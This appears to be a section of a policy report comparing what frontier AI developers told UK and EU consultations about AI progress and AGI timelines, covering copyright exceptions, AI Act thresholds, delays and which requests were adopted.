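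SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the committee thought the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". The committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks, and warned of a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture. Given that concern, it was unlikely to take a developer's forecast on trust, and might have seen a bold one as a bid for favourable rules.

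Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta gave evidence in person. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft and Meta quizzed on AI copyright* reported that those two companies discussed huge advances in AI but seemed to have given little thought to what their work meant for intellectual property.

### The copyright consultation

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 returned to the question of training data with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 (UK government, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). British law already had an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes training a model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the exception applies only when the purpose is non-commercial and the user has lawful access to the work, so a company training a commercial model in Britain could not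 rely on it.

| Option | What would change | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | Developers would need a licence in every case | |
| 2 | Developers could mine copyrighted works without permission | OpenAI |
| 3 | As option 2, but rightsholders could opt out, and developers would disclose more about their training data | The government; Google, with changes |

Two days after the deadline, a minister told the Lords that more than 11,500 people and organisations had replied (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That is more than the 10,068 responses NITRD released for the whole US AI Action Plan.

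Google and OpenAI declined to send anyone to a parliamentary session on the proposals in February. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then wrote to both companies to ask what they had told the government (Mann, 2025, *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright*). Both replied on 2 April. Google (2025) welcomed the chance to share more "now that the consultation deadline has passed".

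### OpenAI's case for a broad exception

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) includes its full reply to the consultation, filed on 25 February. In the reply, OpenAI mentions AGI only in its mission statement, where it defines the term as "AI that's at least as smart as a person". It did not define AGI in its submission to the White House the following month.

The last question in the consultation asked about other developments that might affect copyright. OpenAI used its answer to introduce its reasoning models, which spend more time on a problem before they answer. It said it "can't predict how quickly these models will scale" but expected "more capable AI, in more places, sooner".

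Sixteen days later, in Washington, Lehane called the laws of scaling "incredibly precise" and wrote that America was approaching AGI, but gave no date. The British reply, which also gave no date, had said the pace was unpredictable. The two statements may be compatible, because "scale" in the British reply could refer to how widely people use the models, and a company can know how capability grows with spending without knowing how fast it will spend.

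OpenAI based its case for urgency on investment. It claimed that Stargate, its plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States, was possible because American copyright law has exceptions, including fair use, that protect AI development. It argued that a clear exception in Britain would give companies the certainty they needed to spend billions there. It also warned that if Britain copied the European Union's opt-out, the country would have nothing to set it apart from a much larger market, and researchers would leave.

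The link between copyright and data centers is weaker than this suggests. In another answer, OpenAI listed infrastructure costs, planning rules and energy prices among the things that decide where companies train models. A data center that only runs finished models needs cheap electricity much more than it needs a training exception. OpenAI also warned that developers "may exit the UK market" if rightsholders could restrict the running of a model as well as its training, but that is a reason to exclude the running of models from an opt-out, which doesn't require option 2.

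OpenAI proposed three conditions for its exception. Developers would have to use lawfully obtained copies, not pass those copies on or use them for anything else, and take reasonable steps to stop models from producing infringing material. OpenAI presented the first condition as a way to compensate rightsholders, but the compensation could be the price of one copy for a book and would be nothing for an article that is free to read online.

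It also argued that such exceptions do not harm creative industries economically, because those industries have kept growing in the United States, and in Japan since a 2019 exception. This evidence is weak because most of the Japanese period came before generative AI became popular at the end of 2022, and the industries might have grown faster without the exception. The American figures come from a trade association for technology companies.

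### Google's six-to-twelve-month cycles

Google (2025) did not mention AGI in its fourteen pages. The closest it came to a timeline claim was saying that models were improving rapidly, "with major breakthroughs occurring on 6-12 month cycles". Google gave no endpoint or source for this trend and did not say what counts as a major breakthrough.

Google used its claim about the pace of AI progress to argue against restricting models that developers had trained abroad under looser rules. It said those developers might delay or abandon a British release, and that "even short delays" could deprive the country of some of the productivity that AI offers. On Google's figures, a model that reached Britain a year late would be one or two breakthroughs behind. This is the only place in either reply where the speed of AI progress supports a request. The argument requires only that each new model be noticeably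 more useful than the last, not that AI reach any particular level of capability.

Google's other dated figure is its estimate that AI would bring the UK up to £400 billion in benefits by 2030, for which it cited its own economic impact report.

Google called option 2 the most competitive choice but didn't ask for it. It accepted that rightsholders should be able to opt out, and wanted lighter disclosure rules than the government had suggested. Google also wanted to keep the exception for non-commercial research and add one for commercial research, but didn't define commercial research or say whether an opt-out would apply to it. These omissions could matter a great deal, because a company might describe the training of almost any new model as research.

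Google was blunter than OpenAI about payment. It wrote that training on the open web "must be free" and that the right to refuse does not include a right to be paid. It argued that no single work is necessary because a model learns from billions of pieces of data, and cited a study by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, which found that doubling a model's data does not double its output. But the same finding suggests that a developer would lose fairly little if many rightsholders withdrew their works. That makes copyright look less decisive for Britain's future in AI than Google claimed elsewhere in the reply.

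Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, noted that even leading AI companies opposed the government's preferred option as drafted, though for different reasons. OpenAI feared that an easy opt-out would make most copyrighted material unavailable, so that only the richest companies could train advanced models. Google replied, in effect, that opt-outs already worked. It cited research by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, which found that half of news sites blocked the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages and nearly a quarter blocked Google's.

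Those figures explain much of the disagreement. Google can accept an opt-out more easily because it loses about half as many news sites to it as OpenAI does. OpenAI also pointed out that the biggest technology companies own large stores of data and would not license them to competitors. It counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies", although it had described its $500 billion building plan a few pages earlier.

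### Why a date for AGI would have been awkward

Both companies assured the government that AI would not replace creative workers. OpenAI called it a tool that "creates, rather than replaces, opportunities for creative output", and Google described it as a complement to human creativity, not a substitute. A system at least as smart as a person could presumably write a novel or a film score. OpenAI would have given rightsholders their best argument if it had added that such a system would probably exist by January 2029, as Altman had told Bloomberg.

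The investment case for a copyright exception also depends on a slow timetable. Parliament would have to pass the exception, companies choose sites, and builders finish the data centers. Little of that would be complete by 2027. OpenAI described large infrastructure projects as long-term commitments and warned that technical standards for opting out could take years. A company that told ministers AGI was two years away would have had to explain how a new exception could still affect where anyone built AGI.

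Google could have made its warning about late releases much stronger by predicting that AGI was near, since Britain would then risk missing the first AGI and not merely a better chatbot. Google limited its argument to productivity, perhaps because a claim about AGI would have turned a dispute over copyright into one about jobs and safety.

### What the requests achieved

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, but not to change the law. The resulting *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* covers the consultation's options and respondents' views on them. The table compares the 2025 copyright requests with the law as DLA Piper described it in January 2026, because a report can discuss a copyright exception without creating one. The 2023 requests have the usual grades.

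| Request | Made by | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the AI Safety Institute | OpenAI, 2023 | The government put it in charge of its evaluations and safety research | Adopted, but already policy |
| Independent testing before release | OpenAI, 2023 | Leading developers agreed to share models with governments for testing | Adopted in part |
| Coordinate AI rules between countries | OpenAI, 2023 | The government promised to keep working on international governance | Adopted in part |
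| Accept that copyright law allows training | OpenAI, 2023 | The Lords committee opposed commercial use without permission or payment | Contradicted |
| Broad exception for data mining | OpenAI, 2025 | Exception still limited to non-commercial purposes | Not law in January 2026 |
| Exception with an opt-out and lighter disclosure | Google, 2025 | As above | Not law in January 2026 |
| Exception for commercial research | Google, 2025 | As above | Not law in January 2026 |
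| Keep the non-commercial exception | Google, 2025 | Still in force | Kept |

Ministers have also stopped describing the opt-out exception as their preferred option, after fierce opposition from musicians, authors and publishers. OpenAI and Google therefore did not get the new exceptions they wanted, despite being frontier developers. Neither company had given the government a date for AGI.

In January 2026, Google's head of intellectual property policy made the company's case again to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2026) in a new inquiry on AI and copyright.

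### The human rights inquiry and the missing frontier bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, took written evidence on AI from 25 July to 5 September 2025, according to ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, then appeared in person. Executives from Meta and Microsoft attended the final session on 25 February 2026, as did the government's AI minister.

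The Joint Committee on Human Rights itself raised the most extreme dangers at that session, which it opened by recalling that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, had warned of an existential risk to humanity. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that the executives thought international regulation was essential to deal with the safety of advanced AI, and would welcome more uniform standards worldwide. Uniform standards would spare them from adapting products to each country, but would take a long time to negotiate, which makes them a poor solution for anyone who expects AGI within a few years.

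On 14 September 2026 the committee recommended a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This differs from the international standards the executives had favoured, though a British law need not conflict with them.

The government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI. The Conservatives made a case for binding duties on developers in February 2024. In the King's Speech that July, which lists a government's plans for legislation, Labour said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026, a week before the committee reported, lists no bill to do this.

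A bill introduced in early 2027 would probably take most of a year to pass, and regulators would then need time to write the detailed rules. So developers' new duties would be unlikely to begin before the end of 2027, the latest date in the range Anthropic gave the White House.

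## EU consultations

No frontier developer seems to have given a date for AGI in an EU consultation. Meta came closest to a timeline claim in October 2025, when it wrote of the "relentless pace" of AI and argued that the EU should delete its rules on the most capable models. The EU kept those rules but postponed other duties under the AI Act, mainly to lower compliance costs and because the technical standards were late.

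### The consultations and the replies

The AI Act classes models usable for many tasks, including frontier models, as general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers must document these models and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as a model helping people carry out large cyberattacks. The Commission consulted on two documents that explain these duties, a voluntary code of practice and guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover.

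| Subject | Open for replies | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI code of practice | July to September 2024 | Code, 10 July 2025 |
| GPAI guidelines | April to May 2025 | Guidelines, 18 July 2025 |
| Apply AI Strategy, on getting companies and public bodies to use AI | 9 April to 4 June 2025 | Strategy, 8 October 2025 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | 9 April to 3 July 2025 | A planned bill |
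| Digital omnibus, which amends several laws at once | September to 14 October 2025 | Proposals, 19 November 2025; AI part in force 27 July 2026 |
| Digital Fitness Check, a review of EU digital law | November 2025 to 11 March 2026 | A continuing review |

The Commission's consultations drew far fewer responses than the US consultation on the AI Action Plan, which received over 10,000. Euronews (2025) reported that three calls before the one on the omnibus, including the call on the Apply AI Strategy, received 718 responses in total.

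The developers' replies are also harder to trace. Several, including Meta's replies of October 2025 and March 2026, are in the lobby register of the German parliament, where companies post position papers they have sent to German officials. OpenAI's entry, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), lists no papers. It gives the company's two aims as a competitive application of the AI Act in Germany and a German AI safety institute.

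Microsoft's entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), lists nine papers that the company sent to German officials between December 2024 and March 2026. Two of its stated aims, practical rules on watermarking and a sensible division of duties between the companies that build models and those that use them, do not depend on when AGI arrives.

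Anthropic and Mistral don't appear to have published replies to any of these consultations. The Commission's "Have Your Say" site would show whether they replied to the calls it hosted. For the code and the guidelines, no developer's timeline claim is publicly known, nor is any request specific enough to check against the final text.

### Meta's "relentless pace"

Meta (2025) sent a 31-page reply to the digital omnibus consultation on 14 October, the last day. Meta asked the Commission to pause the whole AI Act and then reform it, including by deleting the chapter on GPAI. The reply does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and gives no date for any future capability. Eleven weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had written in a public letter that superintelligence was "now in sight".

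Meta argued that detailed rules written in advance "simply cannot keep up with innovation", and that the EU should therefore regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying models. Its claim about the pace of innovation describes a trend without an endpoint, and is vague because Meta gave no rate.

Meta's main example was the threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Meta objected that developers can't count these steps precisely, and noted that even the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. An error of that size would matter only for models close to the threshold. If training compute doubles every six months, as Google told the White House it had historically done, it grows by 30% in about ten weeks.

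Meta's other, stronger objection to the threshold is that compute is a poor measure of danger. It pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and a model from Stanford could reason about as well as the leading models at a fraction of the training cost. But it also warned that a malicious actor could use such an efficient model instead of an enormous computer. That is a reason to cover more models or to measure what models can do, rather than to remove the rules for all of them.

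Meta also wrote that capabilities "emerge unpredictably" during training, and that the systemic risks behind the GPAI rules "have not materialised". If the developer can't predict what a model will be able to do, testing each one before release seems more important. If progress is relentless, the absence of disasters so far is weak evidence about the next generation of models. Six months after Meta's reply, the Commission was talking to Anthropic about its cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026).

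Some of Meta's complaints are sound under any AGI timeline. The Act requires developers to evaluate models with standardised methods that, according to Meta, did not yet exist. A company might have to deal with more than 130 authorities after a single incident. Meta estimated that the GPAI rules would require millions of euros per model release and tens of full-time staff. That would be a serious burden for a startup but not for Meta, which was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure.

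Meta spent about a page of its submission on replaceable batteries. EU rules due in February 2027 would have required smart glasses to have user-removable batteries, and Meta objected that manufacturers would get less than one product cycle to adapt. At least in this document, Meta appears to be planning for ordinary business in 2027, as Google does in its request about patent reviews in Washington.

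Meta (2026) replied to the Digital Fitness Check five months later. The summary and introduction of its 44-page filing give no date for AGI. In a footnote, Meta quoted RAND Europe, a research institute, as saying that the window for securing AI competitiveness was "a matter of years, not decades". That remark is about Europe's economy, and Meta used it to support a request to stop new digital laws until the Commission had reviewed the existing ones. Meta also complained that regulatory uncertainty had delayed its AI assistant in the EU by nearly 18 months, and that Europeans then got a text-only version.

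### A threshold that would last twenty months

Another reply on the omnibus, *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), names no author. It was probably Google's, since it discusses traffic from Google Search, web browsers, phones and cloud services from a provider's point of view. It doesn't mention AGI or predict when any capability will arrive.

The submission called the AI Act's technical thresholds "already outdated" and asked for the systemic-risk threshold to be raised from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs. Google's figure from Washington was that compute doubles every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. If Google also wrote this submission, then by its own figure a threshold of 10^26 set in October 2025 would be as outdated by June 2027 as 10^25 was in October 2025.

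The request to raise the limit tenfold is more reasonable than it looks. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, and at the trend rate, training compute would have grown about 13-fold over the next 22 months. A tenfold increase would put the limit roughly where it had been relative to the best models. The author also suggested a process for finding models that perform as well as those above the limit with less compute. This process would bring some efficient models back under the rules and would stay useful longer than any fixed limit.

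The rest of the AI section is mostly about preparation time. The Act was to require companies to label AI-generated content from August 2026, but the Commission planned to finish the code of practice on labelling less than a month before then. The author wanted at least six months between the finished code and the start of the requirement. For "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring or built into regulated products, it wanted the Commission to publish guidance sooner, delay the duties, or both. These requests depend on how long a company needs to change its products, so an AGI forecast would have added nothing to them.

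### The same companies in Washington and Brussels

| Company | To Washington | To Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March and April 2025: powerful AI possible by 2027 | No reply known |
| OpenAI | March 2025: America "approaches" AGI; October 2025: China's goal for 2030 | No reply known; policy papers on adoption |
| Google | March 2025: "progress toward" AGI; compute doubling every six months | October 2025, if the unsigned reply is Google's: no claim |
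| Meta | March 2025: none reported | October 2025: "relentless pace"; March 2026: "years, not decades", quoted from RAND Europe |
| Microsoft | March 2025: none reported | No reply known; papers to German officials |
| Mistral | March 2025: none reported | No reply known; open letters |

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that gave the US government a date but apparently gave the EU none. No company is known to have done the reverse. Google's wording also became weaker, but the two filings were seven months apart, and it is uncertain who wrote the second.

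OpenAI's papers offer a closer comparison, although they are not consultation replies. On 6 October 2025, OpenAI and a startup association released 20 ideas for getting Europeans to use AI, announced in OpenAI's *Accelerating AI adoption in Europe* (2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s “Hacktivate AI” report urges Europe to cut red tape*, the ideas included learning accounts, funding vouchers and tax incentives. Three weeks later, OpenAI's letter to the White House was instead about electricity and the rivalry with China.

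OpenAI's reason for urgency in Europe was also different. Its *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026), published in January, says Europe's most important task is to "close the capability overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and what people use it for. This would be a good reason to act even if AI stopped improving. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs* reported that OpenAI's first EU blueprint, from April 2025, had asked policymakers to "reset and rethink" how they regulate AI.

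The most likely explanation is that AGI forecasts are useful for different purposes in the US and the EU. American officials could use them to justify chip controls and power stations. The Commission already had a law on the most capable models, so a company that wanted lighter rules had good reason not to say that much more capable ones would arrive soon. Anthropic had less reason to be quiet, since it supports safety testing. Its silence may only mean that it didn't file a response or that its response attracted no attention.

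Respondents to the consultations could include forecasts. RAND Europe used its reply on the Cloud and AI Development Act to examine what "current and projected AI capabilities" could mean for the EU (Shamir and Negele, 2025, *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*). Industry replies to the same consultation split over digital sovereignty. Some technology companies feared rules that would shut out foreign cloud providers, while others hoped for protection from foreign monopolies (Agence Europe, *Issue of digital sovereignty divides industry following European consultation*).

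### Fast progress as a reason for opposite policies

Meta concluded that the EU should wait because AI is developing so quickly. Others see that pace as a reason to start safety duties early. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted measures that developers could adopt quickly.

The history of the AI Act partly supports Meta. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and legislators added the GPAI rules late in the negotiations. By October 2025, two companies with different interests were calling the compute threshold obsolete. But the history also shows the risk of waiting until a danger is visible, because the Act took more than three years to become law, and on Google's trend training compute grows 64-fold in three years.

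The right conclusion depends on the rule. A limit of 10^25 FLOPs soon becomes outdated, but a duty to check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon still applies as models change. Rapid progress is therefore a good reason to avoid writing numbers into a law, but a poor reason to oppose the duties themselves. It also makes any fixed delay matter more. In the 16 months by which the EU postponed its main high-risk duties, training compute would grow about sixfold on Google's trend.

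The safety chapter of the code of practice requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They can give a range or probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. Unlike a year given in a consultation letter, the forecast goes to a regulator that can ask about it, concerns particular dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and is not attached to a policy request.

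OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company intended to sign the code once EU bodies had approved it. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* later described the company as the first American AI laboratory to have signed. Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused. By signing, companies that had given the EU no public date for AGI agreed to give its AI Office narrower estimates, which outsiders may never see in full. The commitment extends beyond products sold in Europe. A Commission spokesman told Reuters that Anthropic had to assess risks from services that "may or may not be offered" there.

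### What the requests achieved

| Request | Made by | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole AI Act | Meta; Mistral, for two years | The EU postponed the high-risk duties only | Adopted in part |
| Postpone the high-risk duties | Meta, probably Google | Start moved to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Adopted |
| Delete the GPAI chapter | Meta | The chapter still applies | Absent |
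| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 | Probably Google | Nothing in the Commission's proposal | Absent |
| Stop applying EU copyright rules to training done elsewhere | Meta, probably Google | Nothing in the Commission's proposal | Absent |

The Commission proposed giving systems already on the market six more months to comply with the rules on labelling AI-generated content, which partly met a request in the unsigned reply. It also proposed letting developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, another request in that reply. The Act had allowed this only for high-risk systems.

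The idea of a delay was already popular when Meta replied, although the outcome looks like a success for the company. A group of about 50 business leaders had asked for a two-year "clock-stop" in the summer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* lists Mistral among the signatories. Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose 2024 report on competitiveness prompted much of the simplification drive, called for a pause on the high-risk rules in a speech on 16 September, which Meta cited in its reply.

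Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, reported that on 22 September a Commission official told EU lawmakers there would be no overall moratorium. This was strictly true, because the delay the Commission proposed eight weeks later applied to the high-risk duties and left the GPAI rules in force. The consultation may have changed officials' minds, or the delay may already have been under discussion.

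After proposing the omnibus, the Commission took comments until 11 March 2026, according to Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026). Bitkom, a German digital association whose members include OpenAI, wanted legislators to separate the new dates from the rest of the bill so that they would pass in time (*Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package*, 2026). The omnibus took effect six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

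Employers and banks that use high-risk AI will face their new duties from the new date of 2 December 2027. That is 29 days before the end of the period in which powerful AI could emerge, according to the forecast Anthropic gave the White House. On that forecast, powerful AI could emerge before the duties apply. The rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI), which matter more for AGI itself, have applied since August 2025.

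Developers' influence on the Apply AI Strategy is harder to judge because they and the Commission wanted much the same thing. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, supported the strategy's aims of spreading AI through the economy and the public sector. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* committed about €1 billion to these aims. OpenAI published its 20 ideas two days before the strategy appeared, too late to change the text. The ideas came from a workshop with business and government representatives in September, so some could have reached the drafters earlier.

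Mistral has the best-documented case of influence. In November 2025 it joined Mozilla, Hugging Face and others in an open letter asking the Commission to favour open-source software, including AI. The Commission later told an EU lawmaker that it had taken the industry's push into account in a consultation it opened on 6 January, according to MLex's *Industry’s push for open-source, AI in tech sovereignty reflected in EU consultation* (2026). The American AI Action Plan contains no such official acknowledgement. The Commission's statement shows that the companies influenced the consultation's questions, but not that they influenced a law.

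### Forecasts in the EU's own reasoning

The omnibus doesn't appear to rely on a developer's forecast. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, reports that reducing compliance costs is a core objective in the omnibus's explanatory memorandum. The European Commission says in the proposal that it drew on a public consultation about applying the AI Act, the call for evidence, a panel of small companies and a "reality check" in which businesses described their experience. All of these are about the difficulty of following existing rules.

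*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, criticises the proposal for lacking clear evidence and asks legislators to reconsider the delay. BEUC's objection concerns people's rights when companies use AI on them now. The arguments for and against the delay did not require a view on AGI.

A developer's forecast reached the head of the Commission outside the consultations. In a speech about the EU budget on 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected this in 2026. She used this to argue for a more flexible budget. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence and reported that this included public statements by the heads of AI companies, among them Altman and Amodei, whose essay had been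 much less definite than her speech. Dozens of scientists then asked her to retract the claim.
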